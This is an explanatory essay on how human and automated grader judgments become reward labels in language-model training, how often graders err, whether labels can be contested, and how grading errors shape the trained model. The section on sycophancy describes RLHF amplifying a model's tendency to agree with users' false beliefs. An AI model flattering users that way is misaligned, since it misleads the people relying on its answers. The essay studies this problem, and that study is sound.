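# Contesting the evaluator when AI rewards come from fallible graders

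## How human judgments become AI rewards, and what it means to contest one

An AI language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it to answer questions usefully. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For most of what people ask a chatbot, no formula defines a good answer, so the score has to start from somebody's judgment. A reward label is a judgment of a model's output that developers use to train the model. A grader is the person or program that gives the label.

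Graders make mistakes. Courts and employers have long dealt with mistaken judgments by letting people challenge them, and lawyers and computer scientists have more recently worked out what a challenge needs when software makes the decision. They were mostly thinking of decisions about people, such as refused loans, benefit cuts and deleted posts. It is an open question whether allowing challenges would also make reward labels more reliable, and the answer depends a good deal on how training turns labels into behaviour.

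### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The model produces two answers. Answer A says, in a warm and confident tone, that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. Answer B says more drily that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the user should ask a pharmacist about paracetamol instead. A labeller reads both and clicks B, which is the better answer.

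The developer stores that click as a row containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Some rating screens let the labeller mark how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, that the chosen answer is often better only than the rejected one, and both can be wrong.

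The standard name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model. The reward model is a second model. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, r, which predicts what graders would think. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the usual link between these numbers and the clicks, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

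P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance of a click on B is one half. If B scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the labellers' actual clicks, so the warfarin row pushes B's score up and A's down. One row has little effect, but over many thousands of rows the reward model learns to favour whatever features are more common in winning answers than in losing ones. These may include a warning about drug interactions, but also length or a soothing tone.

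No labeller takes part in the third step. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and, as Nathan Lambert warns in the RLHF Book, it is easy to over-optimise against it. If all goes well, a user who asks about naproxen and a different blood thinner, a pair that no labeller saw, gets a warning. If enough labellers had clicked A, the same steps would have made the soothing answer more common.

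### A key in place of a labeller

Developers also use a second method, without a reward model. For an exam question on the same pharmacology, the answer key might list "paracetamol". A program called a verifier extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with the key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert describes a cycle in which developers sample several answers to each question, move the model towards the correct ones, and repeat the process with the same questions.

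This works for medicine where exam questions already exist. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists 27,000 medical exam questions whose answers were graded by a program using exact match. The training set of *InfiMed2* (2026) includes 1,800 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the reward weights a correct answer nine times as heavily as correct formatting.

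No labeller compares answers here, but the reward still depends on human judgment, because somebody wrote each question and somebody decided which option was correct. *InfiMed2* made three passes through its data and sampled eight answers per question each time, so a single entry in the answer key graded 24 answers. A mistake in the key spoils every grade that depends on it, always in favour of the same wrong answer, while a labeller's mistake spoils only one comparison.

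Even with a correct answer key, a verifier that scores only the final action can reward a model for reaching the right answer by a procedure that would fail on a slightly different patient, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out. Many medical questions also have no single right answer to match, so *Baichuan-M1* (2025) used rule-based checks where an answer was verifiable and a reward model trained on preferences elsewhere. For open-ended questions, *CURE-Med* (2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to score each answer between 0 and 1 for its agreement with a reference answer. The verifier is then itself a language model exercising something like judgment, which largely removes the distinction between checking an answer and judging it.

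### Who the graders are

Most human labels for the best-known models come from paid workforces, which developers usually hire through data vendors. Some of these people are crowd workers who do small tasks for a few cents or dollars each. Others are experts such as physicians, whose time is so expensive that Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, used scoring guides written by AI models instead of involving a doctor in every question. Ordinary users also grade answers when they click a thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two responses, although some companies use those clicks only to compare models, not to train them. The remaining grades come from AI judges, and Lambert reports that many new teams rely on these and skip human data altogether. Developers typically trained these judges on human preferences, so the judges can still carry the labellers' habits and errors into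 every grade.

Paid labellers grade the model, and the buyer of the labels grades their work. Lambert sketches a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI chose labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Many buyers also mix in gold questions, whose answers they set in advance, to catch careless work. If the buyer's gold answer to the warfarin question is A, a labeller who correctly chooses B fails the check.

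### Four kinds of error

A false positive is a bad output that a grader marks as good, for example with a thumbs up. A false negative is a good output that a grader marks as bad. If the answer key says "paracetamol" and the model answers "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, an exact-match verifier gives it zero. In a pairwise comparison, one wrong click causes both errors, since it raises the bad answer's score and lowers the good one's.

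It also matters how mistakes are spread over many labels. Random error is unrelated to any feature of the output, as when labellers misclick equally often towards the left answer and the right. If a hundred people compare the warfarin answers and one in ten misclicks, about ninety clicks still favour B, and collecting more makes the result clearer.

Systematic bias shifts judgments in the same direction whenever some feature is present, so collecting more labels does not remove it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched two-dimensional images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand ended up moving between the viewer and the object, where it only appeared to grasp it. Ten times as many viewers would have made the same mistake, because they would all have seen the same images. With text, the features usually suspected of causing this bias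 are length, formatting and agreement with the user's existing beliefs.

How much a successful challenge achieves depends on the type of error. Correcting a random slip fixes one label among thousands, while correcting a wrong entry in an answer key fixes every grade based on it. If the error comes from a systematic bias, correcting one label changes almost nothing unless the reviewer also looks for other labels with the same cause, and a reviewer who shares the bias will uphold the original label.

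### What makes a judgment contestable

A judgment is contestable if someone can challenge it, have it reconsidered, and get it changed if it was wrong. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), writing about government decisions, emphasize that people must be able to challenge a decision *effectively*, so a complaints address that nobody reads is not enough.

People often confuse the ability to contest a judgment with transparency. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know the basis of the decision but cannot check the number or produce evidence against it. Auditing also differs from contesting a judgment, because an auditor looks at a whole population of decisions. Auditors may well establish that labellers favour long answers, but that finding will leave the warfarin label unchanged. Audits and individual challenges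 complement each other, since a person looking at a single decision can rarely see a bias.

An appeal is a reconsideration started by a party who objects to the judgment, while a second review is started by whoever runs the process, with or without an objection. Zhu and colleagues built a small second review into their training. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, an AI judge compares the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and its preference counts only if the two verdicts agree. The tie triggers this review without anyone objecting. A developer could recheck every label this way and still give outsiders no way to contest one.

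Researchers also use the term recourse, which means being able to reverse a decision by changing one's own circumstances. A refused borrower has recourse if, say, paying off a credit card would get the loan approved. An appeal challenges the original decision, while recourse leaves it unchallenged. Reinforcement learning offers only recourse, because the training program changes the model's answers until they score well, whether or not the grader was right.

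In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) identified the steps of a challenge from 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. The affected person needs to know that a decision exists and that they can contest it. They need an explanation, a route to a review, the review itself, and then a new decision. For reward labels, four parts matter most.

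The first is notice. A vendor usually hears when a buyer rejects a batch, but when a labeller clicks A over B, the click goes into a file and nobody is told. *Challenging the Machine*, a 2024 Lawfare article by the organisers of a workshop on government AI, treats notice in its recommendations as a prerequisite for everything else, and adds that people must be able to act on it.

Then the objector needs grounds: a stated test of what makes a label wrong and some evidence that this one fails it. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers who never got access to the evidence won 1 of 11, and those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart coded the cases alone and thinks selection effects almost certainly explain the gap, so the figures can't establish that access helps challengers win. Stewart proposes letting people resubmit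 their case with one input changed to see whether the result changes, and this remedy also applies to reward models. Anyone with access to the reward model can remove the soothing opening from answer A, score it again, and see how much the tone affected the score. The test is less clean with a human labeller who has already read the first version.

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result, and preferably some independence from the person who made the original decision. Several submissions to the Australian consultation wanted an outside body, such as an ombudsman. Others saw a practical case for internal review, since the organisation that made a decision is best placed to reverse it. National Australia Bank pointed out that a human who remakes a decision can bring in new bias, and that another human might not reach the same result.

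The last step is the remedy, which is harder than it sounds. Correcting a judgment in the dataset does not change a reward model already trained on it, and refitting the reward model does not change a language model already trained against the old version. An appeal therefore has to succeed before the training run, or someone has to pay for another run.

Designers can choose how tightly to specify a right to contest. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort contestation schemes along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. The first is whether a scheme sets details in advance, such as deadlines for complaints and replies, or only declares that the right exists. The second is whether it offers procedure alone or also names the grounds on which a challenge succeeds. A labelling contract under which vendors "may dispute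 rejections" specifies neither details nor grounds. A tighter contract could give the vendor seven days and reverse the rejection if two physicians find the chosen answer safer. The named grounds probably matter more for accuracy than the deadlines, because without them the second decision is just another opinion.

### The comparison with work platforms

Online work and social media platforms have done something like this for years, using large numbers of quick judgments, often from people with no training in judging.

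| Who judges | What they judge | What a wrongly harsh judgment does | Who has reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requester on a crowdwork site | A worker's finished task | The worker loses the pay | The worker |
| A passenger | A driver's trip | The driver's average falls, and at worst the account goes | The driver |
| A social media platform | A user's post | The post or account disappears | The user |
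| A grader of AI outputs | A model's answer | The model gives good answers of that kind less often | Nobody, unless the process appoints someone |

Social media platforms are useful mainly as examples of how appeals go wrong. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Many found no instructions for appealing, or appealed and never got an answer.

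The comparison with workers becomes less exact in the last row of the table. A worker who loses pay knows and cares about it, and often has information the judge lacked, such as the road closure that caused a late arrival. A model loses no wages, but the grade changes the model itself, and the people with the most at stake are future users, who will never see the label. Undeserved good grades also have different effects. A driver with five unearned stars keeps quiet and drives much as before, while a model with an unearned reward becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Reward labels are easier to review in one respect, because the graded work is preserved. Nobody can watch the trip again, but both warfarin answers are still on file word for word, and a second grader can judge them without knowing which one the first grader chose.

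A paid labeller's rejected batch, by contrast, is itself rejected crowdwork. An appeal here can serve both fairness and accuracy. If the labeller who failed the faulty gold question objects and a physician confirms the error, the labeller gets paid and the buyer corrects a gold answer that would have kept causing good labellers to fail. A buyer who pays every labeller who complains, without rereading any labels, may treat them decently but learns nothing about the data. If the buyer instead has three physicians quietly redo the rejected batch, the labels improve, but the labeller who was right the first time is never told or paid.

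## Measuring how often graders are wrong

Developers need the right answers to count a grader's mistakes, but if they had those answers, they would have little need for the grader. Researchers therefore estimate error rates indirectly. They compare graders with each other, show one grader the same item twice, ask experts to relabel a sample, or score the labelled answers with a reward model and look for conflicts between the scores and the labels. These methods catch different errors, and most of them can miss a bias that everyone shares.

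### Agreement between graders

Suppose two people compare the warfarin answers from the previous section. Each picks the better answer with probability a, independently of the other. They agree if both are right, which has probability a², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)²:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1). To use this formula, we have to assume that the graders do better than chance, because graders who are right 24% of the time agree exactly as often as graders who are right 76% of the time.

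*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 agreement rates of about 63% at Anthropic and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. The formula converts these to accuracies of about 76% and 84%. The first conversion is shaky because the 63% came from comparing Anthropic's researchers with its crowd workers, and the two groups were probably not equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the workers were right only 66% of the time.

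Newer datasets give similar figures. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 83%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, but under the formula's assumptions, a model that was always right would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80% on pairs of legal answers, which implies an accuracy of about 89%. That check covered 5% of 1,331 pairs, so sampling error alone could move the agreement figure by ten points either way.

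Raw agreement also depends on how often graders use each label. Two careless graders who each approve 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa or related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, with 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. The correction stops working when everything gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked all 400 preferences in a benchmark as still valid, so kappa was undefined even though they agreed completely. Published figures also depend on which items they include. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.70 for its preference labels, but it discarded 15% of the samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

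Annotators may disagree because the choice is close, not because they are careless. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read the answers they were comparing. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, and their rereading looks more like indecision than carelessness.

The formula overestimates accuracy most when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons the worse answer has a more soothing tone, and both graders always prefer it. In the other 80%, each grader is independently right 90% of the time. Their real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. But they agree on every soothing pair and on 82% of the rest, which makes 85.6% overall, and the formula converts that into an accuracy of 92%. Adding more graders with the same weakness would not reveal this 20-point error. Uneven difficulty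 also inflates the estimate. If half the pairs are obvious and graders can only guess on the other half, accuracy is 75% but the formula gives 85%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one way a shared bias could arise. Labellers who spend their shifts reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the average chance rises by f × δ. If strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and δ is 15 points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and buying more labels doesn't remove the shift. Similar working conditions also make the labels less informative. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, are about as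 informative as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the idea as a hypothesis to audit. A developer who keeps timestamps and rater identities could start by checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts.

### The same item shown twice

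Showing a grader the same item again separates that grader's own inconsistency from disagreement between graders. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. Even on their own questions, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a move to "about the same" counts as a change.

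A grader can also be consistent and still disagree with other graders. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original, but agreement between raters on overall similarity was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37). The raters seem to have applied stable but different standards. All of them would pass a retest, and so would a grader who is always swayed by the soothing answer. Retesting detects random error, but it misses some of it if the grader remembers the first answer.

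In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use tests of this kind to argue that many labels do not record a preference. They distinguish four kinds of consistency: over time, across wordings, across the order of answers, and across items that involve the same value. They used data from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful).

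Ghafouri and colleagues first measured how often the same annotator scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had scored the same reply from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the annotator had no view to report. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, formed on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator gave a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced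 once and evasive the next time. Four were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The last was a genuine but unsettled preference, with scores of 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement.

The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of each exchange, since they could not see what an annotator was thinking. They also picked only inconsistent cases, so we can't use the 25 out of 44 to estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

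The wording test used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms. Three pairs were treated as the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was plainly worse, and in 7.9% of cases an annotator rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one decision is doubtful. One prompt in that pair asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other drops that phrase and asks for "detailed steps". An annotator could reasonably find the second more dangerous.

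Retests are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Experts and reward models as a check

An expert can catch a mistake that labellers make consistently. If labellers always choose the soothing warfarin answer, a pharmacist who rereads the pair will object. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%. These figures measure the annotators' accuracy only if the experts are always right, and the experts who compared research reports matched each other only 71% of the time. If Yan's experts were right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently of the annotators, the human annotators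 were right about 75% of the time. An expert check also misses any bias that experts and labellers share, such as a preference for long answers, and an expert who can see the first label may defer to it.

Experts are expensive, so researchers also check labels by machine. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences from Anthropic, shuffling the data each time, and averaged their scores for each pair of answers. For about 25% of pairs, the average favoured the answer that the labeller had rejected. One labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the labeller's choice, and for 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly favoured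 the other answer.

That is good evidence that the method finds unusual labels, but weaker evidence that it finds wrong ones, because all ten reward models were trained on the labels they were used to check. If most labellers preferred a soothing tone, the models would learn to favour it too, and would flag the labels of the few people it didn't sway. A reward model trained on other data avoids this particular problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied one to several public datasets and found that it often conflicted with the GPT-4 scores in the UltraFeedback dataset. But a conflict only shows that the two disagree, so someone still has to read the pair of responses to judge whether the original label is wrong.

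*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors, to estimate the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
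| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The software flagged these labels, but no person confirmed that they were wrong. Its estimate for HH-RLHF is 39%, while the ten reward models gave 25%. The figure for SHP is suspicious in itself, since a program that could not predict the labels at all might easily flag close to half of them. Pan and colleagues also work with labels on single answers, whereas the HH-RLHF labellers compared pairs, and an answer preferred only because the other was worse can look mislabelled when judged alone. The flags are a reasonable way to choose which labels to reread, but they are poor estimates of the error rate.

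### Removing the inconsistent raters

A developer who can measure raters' inconsistency may want to drop the least consistent ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this on PluriHarms, they found that the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale.

The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper makes both effects look smaller. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so dropping either half moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed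 it on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts. The dataset was also deliberately filled with borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, so the rate in ordinary data is probably lower. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many flips come from chance.

Even 11% would be useful if the new verdicts were better, but it isn't clear that they are. The filter compared how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It treated low variation within a theme as a sign of real preferences, and did not use retests. But PluriHarms mixes mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who reads each one carefully may vary a good deal within a theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything involving children looks consistent. If the filter removed careful annotators and kept strict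 ones, that is why the verdicts became stricter.

A more favourable explanation is that people who answer at random average about 50, so if careful raters average more than that, random answering will look like leniency, and removing it corrects the result. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that politics, education and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude a demographic group, though it may still exclude a point of view. A retest could help to decide between these explanations, because an annotator who gives a prompt 30 in March and again in April is lenient rather than confused. The filter changes whose ratings count, but nobody has yet shown that it corrects them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

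### What makes a label wrong

The accuracy formula assumes that there is a right answer. That holds for the warfarin question, but it is much less obvious for a harm rating. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, and a wrong label means something different in each.

The grounds for appealing annotators' decisions depend on the annotators' role. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI described its 2022 labelling in roughly these terms, and it set a soft pass mark of 75% when checking whether labellers agreed with its researchers. Annotators may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature, in which case their decision counts because they are a random or representative sample of the public, whether or not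 it matches any outside standard.

| Annotators' role | A label is wrong if | An appeal could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have decided otherwise | The guidelines point the other way |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact is otherwise | A drug reference or a study contradicts the label |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports those views | The sample was skewed, or a rater misread the item |
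| Authority | The process broke its own rules | The developer chose or excluded raters improperly |

Coyne points out that agreement between graders is a sensible check only if they all have the same target, such as the designers' wishes or a fact. If annotators represent a divided public, a developer should expect them to disagree. Screening them with the designers' gold questions would then remove people whose views the developer set out to collect.

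The difference matters most when graders split evenly. Li and colleagues found that raters disagreed widely about a prompt asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Suppose 50 of 100 raters call the prompt harmful and 50 do not.

If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can read the prompt and decide, which makes 50 of the labels wrong. Someone contesting a label could argue that the company's policy permits questions about published research. If the question is factual, such as whether answering makes self-harm more likely, half the raters are mistaken, but the vote doesn't show which half, and neither would adding a rater to break the tie. An appeal would need outside evidence, such as clinical studies.

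If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the even split is the answer, and the hundred ratings could all be correct. The developer introduces an error if it stores the prompt as simply "harmful" or "harmless", because that discards the split. An objector could ask the developer to restore the percentage, or could challenge the sample of raters. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, so a pool with few such people would tend to give lower ones.

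If the raters have the authority to decide which label is correct, the process needs a rule for ties, and an appeal can only claim that somebody broke the rules. Dropping inconsistent raters would be grounds for an appeal, unless the developer could show that they had answered at random. If the labels are evidence about a fact, dropping those raters is ordinary quality control, provided that it makes the labels more accurate.

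Many developers never tell annotators which role they have. Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves annotators to guess whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement in the field. Two annotators who disagree about the self-harm prompt may be answering different questions, and a second review will reproduce the disagreement unless it first specifies which question to answer.

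## Tracing what grading errors do to the trained model

Deciding whether people should be able to challenge reward labels requires knowing what wrong labels do when nobody challenges them. Training can succeed despite many wrong grades, but another kind of error can ruin it at a much lower rate. The difference depends mostly on whether the errors are related to what the answers say.

### Errors that ignore the answer

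Suppose a verifier should give 1 to every good answer and 0 to every bad one, but it accepts a share FP of the bad answers and rejects a share FN of the good ones. A good answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a bad answer earns FP. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier, is

J = 1 − FP − FN

If the verifier accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.7. Good answers still get higher rewards on average, so training pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly. The direction reverses only if the two rates add up to more than 1, which means the grader is worse than random guessing.

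Preferences shrink in a similar way. Suppose 90% of labellers would choose the warfarin answer that warns about bleeding, but a fault in the rating screen flips 20% of all clicks at random. The recorded preference is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of wins divided by losses. The safer answer still scores higher, but the difference falls by more than half, from 2.20 to 1.05.

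Random errors weaken strong preferences the most. With the same 20% of clicks flipped, the log-odds of a 99% preference fall from 4.60 to 1.35, while those of a 60% preference fall only from 0.41 to 0.24. A fault that nearly everyone notices therefore goes from counting about eleven times as much as a slight difference in taste to less than six times as much. The errors keep the answers in the right order, but they make serious faults look more like trivial ones. More labels restore the lost precision, and a developer needs about 2.8 times as many (1 divided by 0.6²) to detect a slight preference as reliably as before.

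### A bias that more labels confirm

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. Four graders in five choose between them at random, and the fifth always picks the longer one. The longer answer wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove it. Likewise, collecting more customer ratings doesn't remove the effect of a prejudice that customers share.

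Training can then enlarge the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the model that results from maximising reward under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A higher β means the developer optimises harder for reward.

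If half of the starting model's answers are long and β = 1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5, so 60% of answers come out long, the same share as in the labels. The share rises to 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10, even though only one grader in five had the bias. Some developers instead sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If they sample four and only length affects the score, a long answer is chosen unless all four are short, so 94% of the chosen answers are long.

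Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Under light optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, the average predicts the result poorly, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, little changes, because the reward multiplies a probability that is close to zero. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

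Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. But someone has to identify the bias before penalizing it.

### One training step with eight answers

Developers who train with a verifier often use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to one question, the verifier grades them, and the training program gives each answer a weight by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

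weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive weight makes an answer more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The verifier's mistakes change these weights.

| What the verifier does | Weights of the two right answers | Weights of the six wrong answers |
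|---|---|---|
| Grades all eight correctly | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Rejects one right answer | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |
| Accepts one wrong answer as well as the two right ones | +1.29 each | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for the other five |
| Rejects both right answers | 0 each | 0 each |
| Rejects both right answers and accepts a wrong one | −0.38 each | +2.65 for one, −0.38 for the other five |

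Rejecting one right answer lowers its weight from +1.73 to −0.38, so the program now discourages it exactly as much as the wrong ones. The other right answer's weight rises to +2.65. If the verifier rejected the first only because it used "acetaminophen" where the key used "paracetamol", the model learns to write "paracetamol" and loses very little. This is partly why training can work despite many false negatives.

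The model can learn from a question despite these errors only if the verifier accepts at least one right answer. When the verifier rejects both right answers, all eight rewards are equal, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is most likely on hard questions, where right answers are rare. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

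A false positive changes a wrong answer's weight from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as a right answer's. The problem is worse on hard questions because the model gives more wrong answers that the verifier might accept. If a model is right 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, nearly half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

When an entry in the answer key is wrong, as in the last row of the table, the right answers fail and any answer that shares the key's mistake gets the largest push of all. Whichever grading error occurs, correcting one grade before the update changes the weights of all eight answers, because each weight depends on the whole group.

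### From one step to a whole run

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how random errors affect these weights over a long run. On average, a right answer's weight exceeds a wrong one's by J divided by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. For the eight answers and a perfect verifier, this gap is 1 / 0.433 = 2.31, from −0.58 to +1.73. If the verifier flips 20% of its grades, J falls to 0.6 and the standard deviation rises to 0.477, so the gap in large groups is 1.26. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also separates these two effects. The errors weaken the signal, and dividing by the standard deviation of the noisier rewards changes it again.

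The theory predicts that wrong answers will eventually disappear as long as J is positive, however noisy the grades. If J is zero the model drifts, and if J is negative the wrong answers take over. The agreement rates in the previous section implied that labellers are right 76% to 84% of the time. If all their mistakes were random, their J would be between 0.52 and 0.68.

False negatives slow the late stages of training, though. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers in these stages is inversely proportional to the square of the training time. If there are any false negatives, it is inversely proportional to the training time itself. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times as much training instead of about three times as much.

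Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model on Python problems and corrupting the grades. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean grades. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so J doesn't capture everything about the errors.

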